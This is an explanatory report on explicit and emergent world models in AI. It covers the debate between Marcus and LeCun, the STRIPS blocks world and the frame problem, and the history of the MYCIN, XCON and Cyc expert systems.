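# Explicit and Emergent World Models as a Basis for Reliable AI

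## The argument for explicit world models and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that a system uses to track the state of that part and predict what follows. For example, a conventional chess program such as Stockfish stores a record of which piece stands on which square and updates it after every move. The program can find the white queen by looking it up in this record. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, receives the same game as a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", and produces text that plausibly comes next. It has no built-in record of the board. If it tracks the pieces at all, it does so somewhere among billions of numbers that people didn't write and can't simply read.

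Some researchers think people can trust an AI system only if it reasons over an explicit model of objects, causes and time. Others answer that networks form good enough models by themselves. The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. In the late 1960s, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table by consulting a model of this kind.

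"State" here means everything about a situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, the state includes the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the king has already moved (which rules out castling), and the earlier positions, because a position that occurs three times can end the game in a draw.

### Networks, and how researchers look inside them

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer feeds it an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) describes the usual approach, which is to train a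 big network on a vast amount of data and then adapt ("fine-tune") it to a particular job.

Most language models are transformers, a 2017 design in which the network compares the tokens in a text to determine which are relevant to each other. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, in conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*), points out that this is feasible for text because the number of possible words is finite. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution over all possible video frames.

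A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with every input, so a running record of a particular chess game would have to be in the activations. Researchers look for such a record with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property of the world, such as whether the square f3 is empty, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test whether the network uses it with an activation edit, in which they change the activations to encode a different board and check whether the network's predicted moves change to fit. Both methods depend on the internals of one particular model, so *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a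 chess-based test of state tracking that needs no access to activations.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "world model", and the choice of definition matters for the argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities within some slice of the world. A database of people and their addresses qualifies, as does a video game's physics engine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), instead requires "compressed, simulatable models" that capture causal structure and yield predictions.

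A model can meet either of these definitions without meeting the other. The address database meets Marcus's definition but not Mitchell's, because it cannot be run forward in time. The ideal gas law, one of LeCun's examples of a good abstraction, meets Mitchell's definition but not Marcus's, because it tracks no entities. It predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature while ignoring individual molecules, which makes it highly compressed and easy to simulate.

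Mitchell also borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. The lowest level is a look-up table, a fixed set of memorised answers. A map of the solar system can be used to answer questions whose answers nobody stored in advance, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, but it doesn't show where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows those future positions too. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. When she wrote, Mitchell saw little evidence that language models contain anything at the simulator end of the scale.

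The question about a heavier Sun calls for a causal model, one that represents what depends on what and can therefore give the result of an intervention. An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. A falling barometer is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not make it rain, and a model that holds only the correlation cannot tell these cases apart. (Editing a network's activations is also a change from outside, but the term for that here is always "activation edit".)

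### Two questions and four kinds of system

Whether a person can read a model and whether a person wrote it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. For most of the history of AI, programmers wrote the models and so could read them, but the answers to the two questions can now differ.

| Kind of model | Where its contents come from | Can a person read it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
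| Hand-written model | People specify them | Yes | Stockfish's board and rules for moves |
| Learned simulator | A separate network learns to predict how an environment changes | Usually not | DreamerV3 |
| Emergent world model | They form inside a network during training on another task | Only indirectly, through probes | The board reportedly encoded in a network trained on Othello moves |
| Code written by a language model | A language model drafts a program | Yes | A generated program that takes a game position and a move and returns the next position |

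DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and then improves by "imagining" future scenarios, as Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* puts it. The row for generated code shows that the two questions are separate, because the code's contents are explicit even though no person wrote them. Real systems also combine approaches from different rows. Marcus notes that Stockfish has for several years used a neural network to evaluate moves, while ordinary code generates the candidate moves from the stored board.

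### The argument in premises

Marcus set out the case at length in 2020 (Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*), building on work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and has pressed it ever since. In an essay of 2023 Marcus compressed *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, into one sentence: AI is unlikely ever to be trustworthy if its makers skip the step of explicit cognitive models (his older name for world models). Put as premises, the argument runs:

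1. Dependable inference about a changing situation needs a stable record of its state, which the system can look up and which can be corrected.
2. Networks trained on prediction do not form such a record.
3. So the builders of AI must supply models of objects, space, time and causation.

The first premise is partly conceptual. A system that answers questions about where things are now must somehow distinguish the ways things could be. Marcus's favourite illustration is a prompt he gave to GPT-2, an early language model, asking where his clothes were if he had left them at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. GPT-2 continued "at my mom's house", which is a location, but the wrong one. A program with a record for the clothes and a field for their location could have looked up the answer, and an engineer could have corrected the field if it was wrong. Marcus makes the same point about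 corrections using Mr Thompson, a character from a children's story. He argues that nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores everything about Mr Thompson, or to the procedure that updates it.

The premise that a system must be able to *look up* the record, though, is an empirical claim about which mechanisms work, and there is evidence on both sides. DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games such as Breakout at superhuman level with no explicit record of the paddle, ball or bricks. Marcus grants this and says such methods work remarkably well in closed domains with enough data. But he also cites an experiment by Kansky and colleagues, who moved Breakout's paddle up a few pixels and found that a trained system performed drastically worse. So the premise looks false for a fixed game but much more plausible for a world that changes.

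The second premise is empirical. Marcus's oldest evidence for it is a toy experiment from 1998. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, so that 1010 had to yield 1010. The network then copied new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it returned 1110. The last digit had always been zero in training, so "copy the last digit" and "always print zero" fitted the data equally well, and the network learned the second rule, which no person would choose. The result is real for this simple kind of network, but it doesn't establish what a large transformer does, and Marcus himself says that such outcomes depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the problem.

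For language models, Marcus relies mostly on observed mistakes, especially illegal chess moves. He argues that a model can get by on statistics in the opening, since White's first move leads to only 20 possible positions and the common continuations appear in thousands of texts. By the middle of the game there are billions of possibilities, too many to memorize. The explanation is plausible, but examples of mistakes soon become outdated. His come from GPT-2 in 2020 and OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and laboratories have since replaced both. A mistake also doesn't show why the output was wrong. In 2023, replying to a claim that a language model had learned a map, Davis proposed a better kind of test, which checks whether the model uses its supposed positions of cities when someone asks it for a distance. Marcus allows one exception to the premise, the Othello network, which he called the only solid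 result he had seen.

Another problem with the second premise is that its meaning shifts. The 2025 definition requires persistence, stability and updating, and an unreadable network could in principle have all of these. In January 2026, Marcus set a stricter requirement in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, writing that a world model needs to be full of "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge". Under that definition, ordinary networks fail however well they behave, because their contents are not explicit. This makes the second premise almost trivially true, so the argument depends entirely on the first. The question is then whether dependable inference requires a model that somebody can read, or only one that is right.

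The conclusion also assumes, beyond the two premises, that no other way of training networks would produce the missing record and that frameworks supplied by people would help. Marcus asks only for "initial frameworks for domains like time, space, and causality", from which a system would learn the rest. He admires the inferences that Douglas Lenat's hand-built system Cyc drew from the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but calls the example disappointing because people had coded the model by hand. He wants a system that infers explicit models from text or video, and in 2020 he knew of none that did this adequately. His case is therefore for explicit models, and only in small part for hand-written ones. He labels two of its central claims conjectures: that nobody can automate the construction of rich models without symbols, prior knowledge and reasoning, and that robust intelligence requires such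 models. He treats reliability as one of many prerequisites for trust, alongside values and good engineering practice.

### Who disagrees, and with which premise

The most direct opponents reject the second premise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text accurately is learning about whatever produced the text. Quanta Magazine lists Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah among those who hold that language models contain small-scale models of reality, though it concludes that the evidence so far points to "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb. Mitchell reports a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

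LeCun agrees with Marcus about language models but disagrees about the remedy. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he left Meta to found a company, AMI, for which he raised a reported $1 billion. For LeCun, a world model predicts the state of the world at time *t* + 1 from its state at time *t* and an action the system might take. A system with such a model can plan by specifying a target state and searching for actions that lead to it. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains two networks together. An encoder turns raw input, such as video, into a more abstract summary, and a predictor forecasts the next summary instead of the next image, which lets the system drop unpredictable details. The known danger is collapse, where the encoder produces the same summary for every input and prediction becomes trivial.

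Such a system would be a learned simulator, and Marcus objected in January 2026 that it is "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network". That description seems fair, since LeCun isn't trying to build something interpretable. Whether the opacity is a flaw depends on the question left open above. Marcus had earlier conceded that, if one reads "state" broadly enough, perhaps any sort of model would fit a definition like LeCun's.

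The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the first premise. By the late 1980s he had concluded that "the world is its own best model" and that explicit representations get in the way. A robot that can look again does not need to store a description that may be out of date. People often thought he rejected all internal representation, and he objected to this. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a passage in which he allows "partial models of the world" and rejects the traditional schemes of AI. His advice works well when the relevant facts are in view. It helps less with the dry cleaning, which is across town, or with a chess game given as a list of moves with no board.

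### What "reliable" might mean

Marcus writes of systems we can "count on", a phrase that covers claims of very different strength. A reliability claim is a statement, supported by evidence, of how often or under which conditions a system will behave correctly.

The weakest kind concerns average success on familiar cases. A tester draws new examples from the same source as the training data and counts the network's errors. Networks often do very well on this test, and the evidence for their success need not involve any world model.

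A stronger claim is that the system will still succeed under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations it was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that researchers from Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its routes were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers closed a random 1 percent of the streets. A program with a consistent street map would have deleted the closed streets and searched again. Anyone who makes this stronger claim has to specify the shift, because a system that copes with closed streets may still fail when a street becomes one-way.

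The strongest claim is a bound on the worst case, meaning that the system will never do a certain thing, or will do it with at most a stated probability, for any input within a stated range. Counting errors on a sample cannot rule out a rare failure on untested inputs, so a claim of "never" needs an argument about how the system works. For example, if the chess program Stockfish has a correct board record and correct move-generation code, it cannot play an illegal move in any position, including positions that have never occurred in a game. Chess makes this argument unusually easy because its rules define the world that the program has to model. No equivalent set of rules defines a hospital ward, so someone has to check that the model matches the ward before a proof about the model is of much use to a patient.

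## How a hand-written model represents objects, time and change

A hand-written model needs a vocabulary for describing a state and rules for how actions change it. Researchers usually explain both with a blocks world simpler than the one in Winograd's SHRDLU. This simpler world has a table, a few blocks and a robot arm that moves one block at a time.

### A small blocks world in STRIPS form

Take three blocks, A, B and C, and three predicates. On(x, y) means that block x sits directly on block y, ontable(x) means that x sits on the table, and clear(x) means that nothing sits on x. That makes twelve facts that can change: six of the form on(x, y), three about the table and three about being clear. A state is a list of the facts that are true, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. At the start, C sits on A, while A and B sit on the table:

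`on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C)`

The arm has two actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts to add | Facts to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| stack(x, y): lift x off the table and put it on y | ontable(x), clear(x), clear(y), x ≠ y | on(x, y) | ontable(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y): lift x off y and put it on the table | on(x, y), clear(x) | ontable(x), clear(y) | on(x, y) |

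This format comes from STRIPS, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The paper *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) uses "world model" for what this report calls a state. Later planning languages kept preconditions and effects. The best known is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. People, and recently language models, use it to write planning problems for standard software to solve.

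Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner could try every available action in every state it reaches, but Nilsson and Fikes expected this to be impractical for a robot with many actions. STRIPS instead compares the goal with the current state and looks for an action that would remove a difference. Here on(A, B) is missing, and stack(A, B) would add it. That action requires A to be clear, which it isn't, but unstack(C, A) would clear it, and the arm can do that immediately. The planner could now stack A on B, but that leads nowhere useful. The goal also requires B on C, and stack(B, C) fails once A is sitting on B. So the search backs up and moves B first, which gives a plan of three steps:

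| Step | Preconditions to look up | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| unstack(C, A) | on(C, A), clear(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C) |
| stack(B, C) | ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C) | on(B, C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B) |
| stack(A, B) | ontable(A), clear(A), clear(B) | on(A, B), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(A) |

A separate checker can verify this plan, so nobody has to trust the planner. For each action, the checker looks up the preconditions in the current list, then makes the deletions and additions. After the last action, it compares the final list with the goal. If the planner had proposed stack(A, B) as its first step, the checker would have rejected it, because clear(A) isn't on the starting list.

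People can also prove things about every possible plan at once. Soutchanski (2025) points out in *Introduction to Situation Calculus* that, in a very similar blocks world, certain physical constraints hold in every state the arm can reach by permitted actions, provided they hold at the start. For example, no block ever sits on two blocks at once. This covers plans of any length, including ones nobody has tried, but only for the model's blocks and not yet for real ones.

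### The frame problem

Those tables rely on an unstated assumption. B stays on the table when C is unstacked only because the program doesn't change facts that neither list mentions. Writing the same world in pure logic, where every conclusion has to follow from a stated premise, shows how much depends on this convention.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the classic language for representing change, the situation calculus, in 1969. S0 is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Every changeable fact gets an extra slot for the situation. If block C starts on block A, then clear(A, S0) is false, while clear(A, do(unstack(C, A), S0)) is true. Logicians call a fact or predicate with such a slot a fluent. In Soutchanski's version, a situation is a history of actions. If the arm takes C off A and then puts it back, the resulting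 situation is different from S0, but the state is the same. Time is represented only by the order of the actions.

An effect axiom for unstacking looks like this:

`on(x, y, s) → clear(y, do(unstack(x, y), s))`

If x is on y, then y is clear after the arm unstacks x from y. Since C is on A in S0, it follows that A is clear after the first step of the plan. The second step, stack(B, C), needs B to be clear and on the table. Both were true in S0, but nothing follows about either of them in the new situation. A conclusion follows logically only if it holds in every world that satisfies the axioms, and a world in which unstacking C knocks B off the table satisfies them perfectly well. Lespérance, in *Reasoning about Action and the Frame Problem*, shows a two-move plan failing in the same way. To complete the proof, somebody has to add frame axioms, which state what an action does not change:

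`ontable(z, s) → ontable(z, do(unstack(x, y), s))`

A hand-written model may need axioms for what an action leaves unchanged, such as a block that stays on the table when the arm unstacks something. Each pairing of an action with a fluent may need one axiom for when the fluent stays true and another for when it stays false, so A actions and F fluents may need up to about 2 × A × F axioms. The blocks world, with two actions and three predicates, needs at most 12. A robot with 100 actions and 500 fluents may need 100,000, and each new action may add another 1,000. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, note that the builder has to think of all these axioms and the program has to reason with them efficiently. The frame problem is how to avoid needing so many.

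### The STRIPS convention and its limits

Nilsson and Fikes took change out of the logic. Cordell Green's earlier system had treated a whole plan as a theorem to prove, frame axioms included, and they blamed this approach for "gross inefficiency". STRIPS uses the theorem prover only within a single state, for example to check whether an action's preconditions hold. Ordinary program code then produces the next state from the add and delete lists.

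This works well, but Lespérance points out that it depends on complete information. Suppose nobody knows whether C is on A or on B. A list of true facts has no good way to express this. If the list omits both facts, C counts as being on neither block, and if it includes one, that may be the wrong one. The original STRIPS could store a statement like "C is on A or C is on B", but it deleted any statement containing a deleted fact. Nilsson and Fikes conceded that this would sometimes remove statements unnecessarily, but accepted the loss to keep the state consistent.

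### Default logic and the Yale shooting problem

Logicians wanted to express persistence within the logic, as a general rule that a fact stays true unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express such a rule because it is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove old conclusions, but a conclusion reached by default must be withdrawn when an exception is found. So researchers developed nonmonotonic logics, among them Raymond Reiter's default logic, which allows rules of the form "if it is consistent to assume p, assume p". For persistence, the rule is to assume that an event doesn't change a fact unless this leads to a contradiction.

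*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) tests the idea on a short story in which a person is alive and someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. A fact persists through an event unless it is "abnormal" with respect to that event, and the logic lets us assume that a fact is not abnormal as long as this is consistent with the other facts and rules. Loading makes the gun loaded. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, so their being alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting and doesn't persist.

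The intended reading follows the story from the beginning. The person is still alive after the gun is loaded. Nothing contradicts the assumption that the gun stays loaded during the wait, so it is loaded when the shot is fired, and the person dies. That death is the only abnormality in this reading.

One can also reason from the end, by first assuming that being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shooting. Nothing chosen so far contradicts this. But then the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired, although it was loaded before the wait. It must have become unloaded during the wait, and the person survives. This reading also has exactly one abnormality. Every reading has at least one, so minimising abnormalities doesn't favour either of the two. If one accepts only conclusions that hold in both, all that follows about the victim is that they end up alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott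 found the same failure in default logic, in McCarthy's circumscription (another way to minimise abnormalities) and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic.

Yoav Shoham proposed fixing this by making the assumptions in order of time, from earliest to latest. Hanks and McDermott agreed that this picks the right reading, but objected that the ordering then determines the result and needs a separate justification. The ordering can also be wrong. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to suppose that the gun was no longer loaded. A reviewer of the 1987 journal version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, doubted that the axioms described the problem properly, and considered it unproved that these logics are inherently incapable of such reasoning. Even so, the example shows that a rule that sounds right in English can have consequences its author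 never intended, and that being able to read the rule does not prevent this.

### Reiter's successor-state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, returned to classical logic and proposed one axiom per fluent that covers both change and persistence. According to *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, Andrew Haas had made a related proposal in 1987, with axioms about what must have caused a given change. For example, if a robot no longer holds an object, it put the object down.

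To construct the axiom for clear, first collect everything that affects it. Unstacking a block from x makes x clear, and stacking a block on x makes it not clear. Then assume that this collection is complete, so that nothing else ever changes whether x is clear. The two effects and the assumption together give:

`clear(x, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃y (a = unstack(y, x)) ∨ (clear(x, s) ∧ ¬∃y (a = stack(y, x)))`

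Block x is clear after action a exactly when a removed a block from x, or when x was already clear and a did not put a block on it. Because a stands for any action at all, this axiom does the work of a frame axiom for every irrelevant action. The proof that got stuck above now goes through. B was clear in S0, and unstack(C, A) doesn't put anything on B, so B is still clear. (The program also needs axioms stating that different names refer to different actions. Otherwise unstack(C, A) might be another name for stack(C, B).)

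The robot with 100 actions and 500 fluents now needs 500 successor-state axioms and 100 precondition axioms, a total of 600 instead of as many as 100,000. It also needs the axioms about names. Their number grows with the square of the number of actions, but software can generate them because they all follow one pattern. Each successor-state axiom stays short as long as few actions affect its fluent.

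Reiter's title describes his method as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that "sometimes" limits the method to simple actions that happen one after another, have no duration, and have definite outcomes and no hidden indirect effects. Brachman and Levesque add that the basic situation calculus does not allow for outside events that nobody has named. If a passing child knocks over the tower, the completeness assumption is false, and every proof that relies on it no longer applies to the real table.

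Even correct axioms can be slow to use. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor-state axioms solve, from the inferential frame problem, which is how to work out efficiently what stays the same. To find out whether B is still clear after a thousand actions, a program may have to apply the axiom a thousand times. Thielscher instead uses axioms that update the whole state, much as STRIPS does, but within logic. Lespérance considers the inferential problem solved in some restricted cases but probably unsolvable in general.

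### Missing preconditions and indirect effects

Reiter's axioms take the preconditions and effects of actions as given, so whoever writes the model has to get them right. According to the blocks model, the arm can stack A on B whenever A is on the table and both blocks are clear. A real arm will also fail if A is stuck to the table, too heavy or covered in grease, or if the power goes out. This is the qualification problem. Lespérance's example is a car with petrol and a charged battery that won't start because somebody has put a potato in the tailpipe. However many conditions one adds, the list is never complete, so it never strictly follows that the action is possible. Soutchanski ignores the "minor" qualifications and treats the stated preconditions as complete. This is a sensible way to get a planner running, but the proof of the three-step plan then rests on a premise known to be false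 of real arms.

The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. Suppose blocks A and B are glued together side by side on the table, and the arm performs stack(A, C). In the model, B is still on the table, because the lists for stack(A, C) include only A and C. In reality, B now hangs from the side of A. An engineer could add a rule that anything glued to a block moves with it, but would then also have to account for anything standing on B.

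Even the small blocks world has an indirect effect that people have had to write in by hand. Whether a block is clear depends entirely on what is on what, but people still have to put clear(y) in the lists, which is easy to forget. Nilsson and Fikes had the same problem with neighbouring objects. If a program has worked out from their positions that two boxes are next to each other, it must drop this conclusion when one of them moves. They stored each derived fact with the basic facts it depends on, so that the program could check that these still held before using it. Reiter's method, as Soutchanski presents it, requires people to find the indirect effects in advance and write them in as direct ones, which Soutchanski calls "a strong assumption".

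### The problem of relevance

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the frame problem a much wider meaning. The essay opens with a fable in which a robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 has this fact in its memory but doesn't infer that the bomb will come along. The designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans, but the bomb explodes while it is still working through irrelevant ones, such as the fact that the walls will keep their colour. A third robot, built to ignore whatever is irrelevant, spends its time identifying things to ignore.

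R1's mistake looks like a missed ramification, whereas its successors can represent every consequence but can't determine which ones to consider. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan distinguishes the two problems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. He judges the logical problem "more-or-less solved", since several methods are now adequate for logic-based AI. The wider, epistemological problem is how a system could determine what is relevant when there is no limit in advance to what might be relevant.

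His example is a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The cup has moved but the teapot hasn't, and if a spoon was in the cup, it has moved too. Most programs follow what McDermott calls the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts they have identified as changed and leaving the rest alone. This keeps the computation small, but it doesn't show whether the program has missed the spoon. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Relevance also depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to register that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to register the newly exposed shelf.

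Shanahan argues that computers' ability to search huge collections doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must first decide what to look for. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody has chosen those two words. People overlook consequences too, so it seems right for engineers to require only that a machine do about as well as people. But as Fodor objected, that standard leaves open when the machine should stop considering consequences.

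Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, doubts that the philosophical objections belong under the same name as the technical problem, calling them "merely superficially related" to it. For someone judging a hand-written model, though, both concern the choice of vocabulary. Fodor illustrated this by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off then changes an astronomical number of facts, and the rule that most actions leave most things alone no longer seems true. The rule works in the blocks world because people chose sensible predicates and left out everything else. They can decide in advance what might matter in a blocks world or in chess, but not in an open-ended collection of everyday facts, such as the one Lenat's team wrote for Cyc. Shanahan notes that researchers who want only better programs, and not human-level intelligence, can ignore Fodor's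 argument.

Neural networks have no list of sentences to update, but according to Shanahan's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some philosophers, including Haselager and Van Rappard in 1998 and Richard Samuels in 2010, argue that the frame problem arises for them too. That seems plausible, because a system that has learned about both bombs and wagons still has to connect the two at the right moment, however it stores them. A transformer does something like this by comparing tokens, and training rather than a programmer determines what it picks out. Current language models usually get the example of the spoon in the cup right, which counts against Fodor's view that relevance is a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation. But such a model has no list of effects to inspect, so an engineer has to test it to find out whether it will overlook the bomb on the wagon.

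## What expert systems and Cyc showed about building models by hand

Researchers chose the blocks world because it is easy to describe. From the 1970s they also wrote models for professional work, usually as expert systems. An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, mostly collected from specialists, to the facts of a particular case. The rules are stored in a knowledge base, and separate general-purpose code, the inference engine, works out which of them apply, so the builders can correct a rule without reprogramming the rest.

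### One rule from MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. In plain English, one of its rules is:

`IF the organism is Gram-negative AND rod-shaped AND grows without oxygen`
`THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides`

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which records a specialist's judgement, not a measured frequency, of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Certainty factors run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If it is only 0.8 certain that the organism grows without oxygen, MYCIN multiplies 0.6 by 0.8 and gets 0.48. If all three conditions are certain, and another rule, about where in the body the infection started, supports *Bacteroides* with 0.7, MYCIN adds 70 percent of the gap between 0.6 and 1, which gives 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88.

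MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it finds rules that would identify one, checks their conditions, and prompts the doctor for anything it can't derive. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a session from June 1978, the user types an answer to each question. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) stress that MYCIN can explain its recommendations and that specialists can easily correct its knowledge, both benefits that people still expect from explicit models.

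### A good score that did not lead to use

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know how the program worked picked the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

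| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. Disagreement among the raters helps explain why MYCIN scored no higher than 65 percent. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the raters would have done, but the other four marked this unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well. The doctors who treated the patients did well partly by prescribing more drugs than needed. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

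On hard meningitis cases, MYCIN chose drugs about as well as specialists did. Its lead of two ratings out of 80 is too small to show that it was better than the best of them. We can also learn little about rare failures from ten cases. Even if they had been a random sample, ten cases without a missed cause would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 25 percent. Yu and colleagues say that tests on several hundred other cases confirmed the program's competence, but they give no figures.

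MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. The evaluation began with a summary that somebody had already extracted from the patient's records and ended with a prescription on paper. On a ward, a doctor would have had to find time to type in the case. Yu and colleagues noted that they had not studied whether doctors would accept the program, whether patients would benefit, what it would cost, or what the legal implications were. They also attributed part of MYCIN's success to its being more up to date than any textbook, an advantage that lasts only as long as somebody keeps reading the journals and revising the rules.

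XCON shows how much work building a model by hand can be. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program, originally called R1, for Digital Equipment Corporation. From about 1980, the company used it to turn customers' orders for computers into complete lists of compatible parts. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had grown over seven years to 6,200 rules, that about half of these changed every year, and that making changes was getting harder. At that rate, about 60 rules changed each week. Any of them might interfere with an old rule, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, too many for anyone to check by reading.

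### What brittleness is

A system is brittle if it fails without warning on cases just outside what its builders encoded. *The Promise and Limitations of AI* (Lenat, 2019) gives the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that somebody uses on a rusty car. The car has reddish-brown spots on its body, with more on the trunk than elsewhere, so the program concludes with 92.71 percent confidence that the patient has measles. A program that rejected the car would be narrow in scope but not brittle, while one that often misdiagnosed ordinary patients would just be inaccurate.

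Several faults can cause such a failure. The knowledge base may lack a fact, for example that cars don't catch diseases, or it may contain facts that conflict. It may contain everything necessary, but the program may run out of time before it finds the answer. Or somebody may have represented the situation with the wrong symbols, for example by entering a car as a patient. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat recalled noticing around 1983 that nearly every part of AI was hitting "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense. His solution was Cyc, a single knowledge base of everyday facts that any program could use.

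### Missing knowledge

The Cyc project began in 1984. According to *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), the staff set out to write down the common knowledge that writers leave unstated, for example that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Lenat thought that programs could not learn such things from text, because they would need them to understand the text. For example, a program needs such knowledge to tell that "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". He planned to enter about a million axioms by hand, so that by the mid-1990s the system would know enough to start learning the rest by reading.

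*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found these facts. A staff member takes a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asks what a reader must know to see that the head is the horse's. The reader must know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff member then generalises this as far as possible, perhaps to "animals have heads", and enters it in CycL, Cyc's logical language. General rules save a lot of work. Recording that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take around a hundred million statements. Cyc instead stores the biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one belongs to the other.

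By 2016 Cyc had 15 million rules, according to WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). The published figures don't all count the same thing, but they show the scale:

| Year | Contents | Effort to date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million hand-written axioms, 100,000 concepts | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2016 | 15 million rules | About three decades | WIRED |
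| 2019 | 24.5 million rules | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Lenat |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of assertions | 2,000 person-years | Lenat and Marcus |

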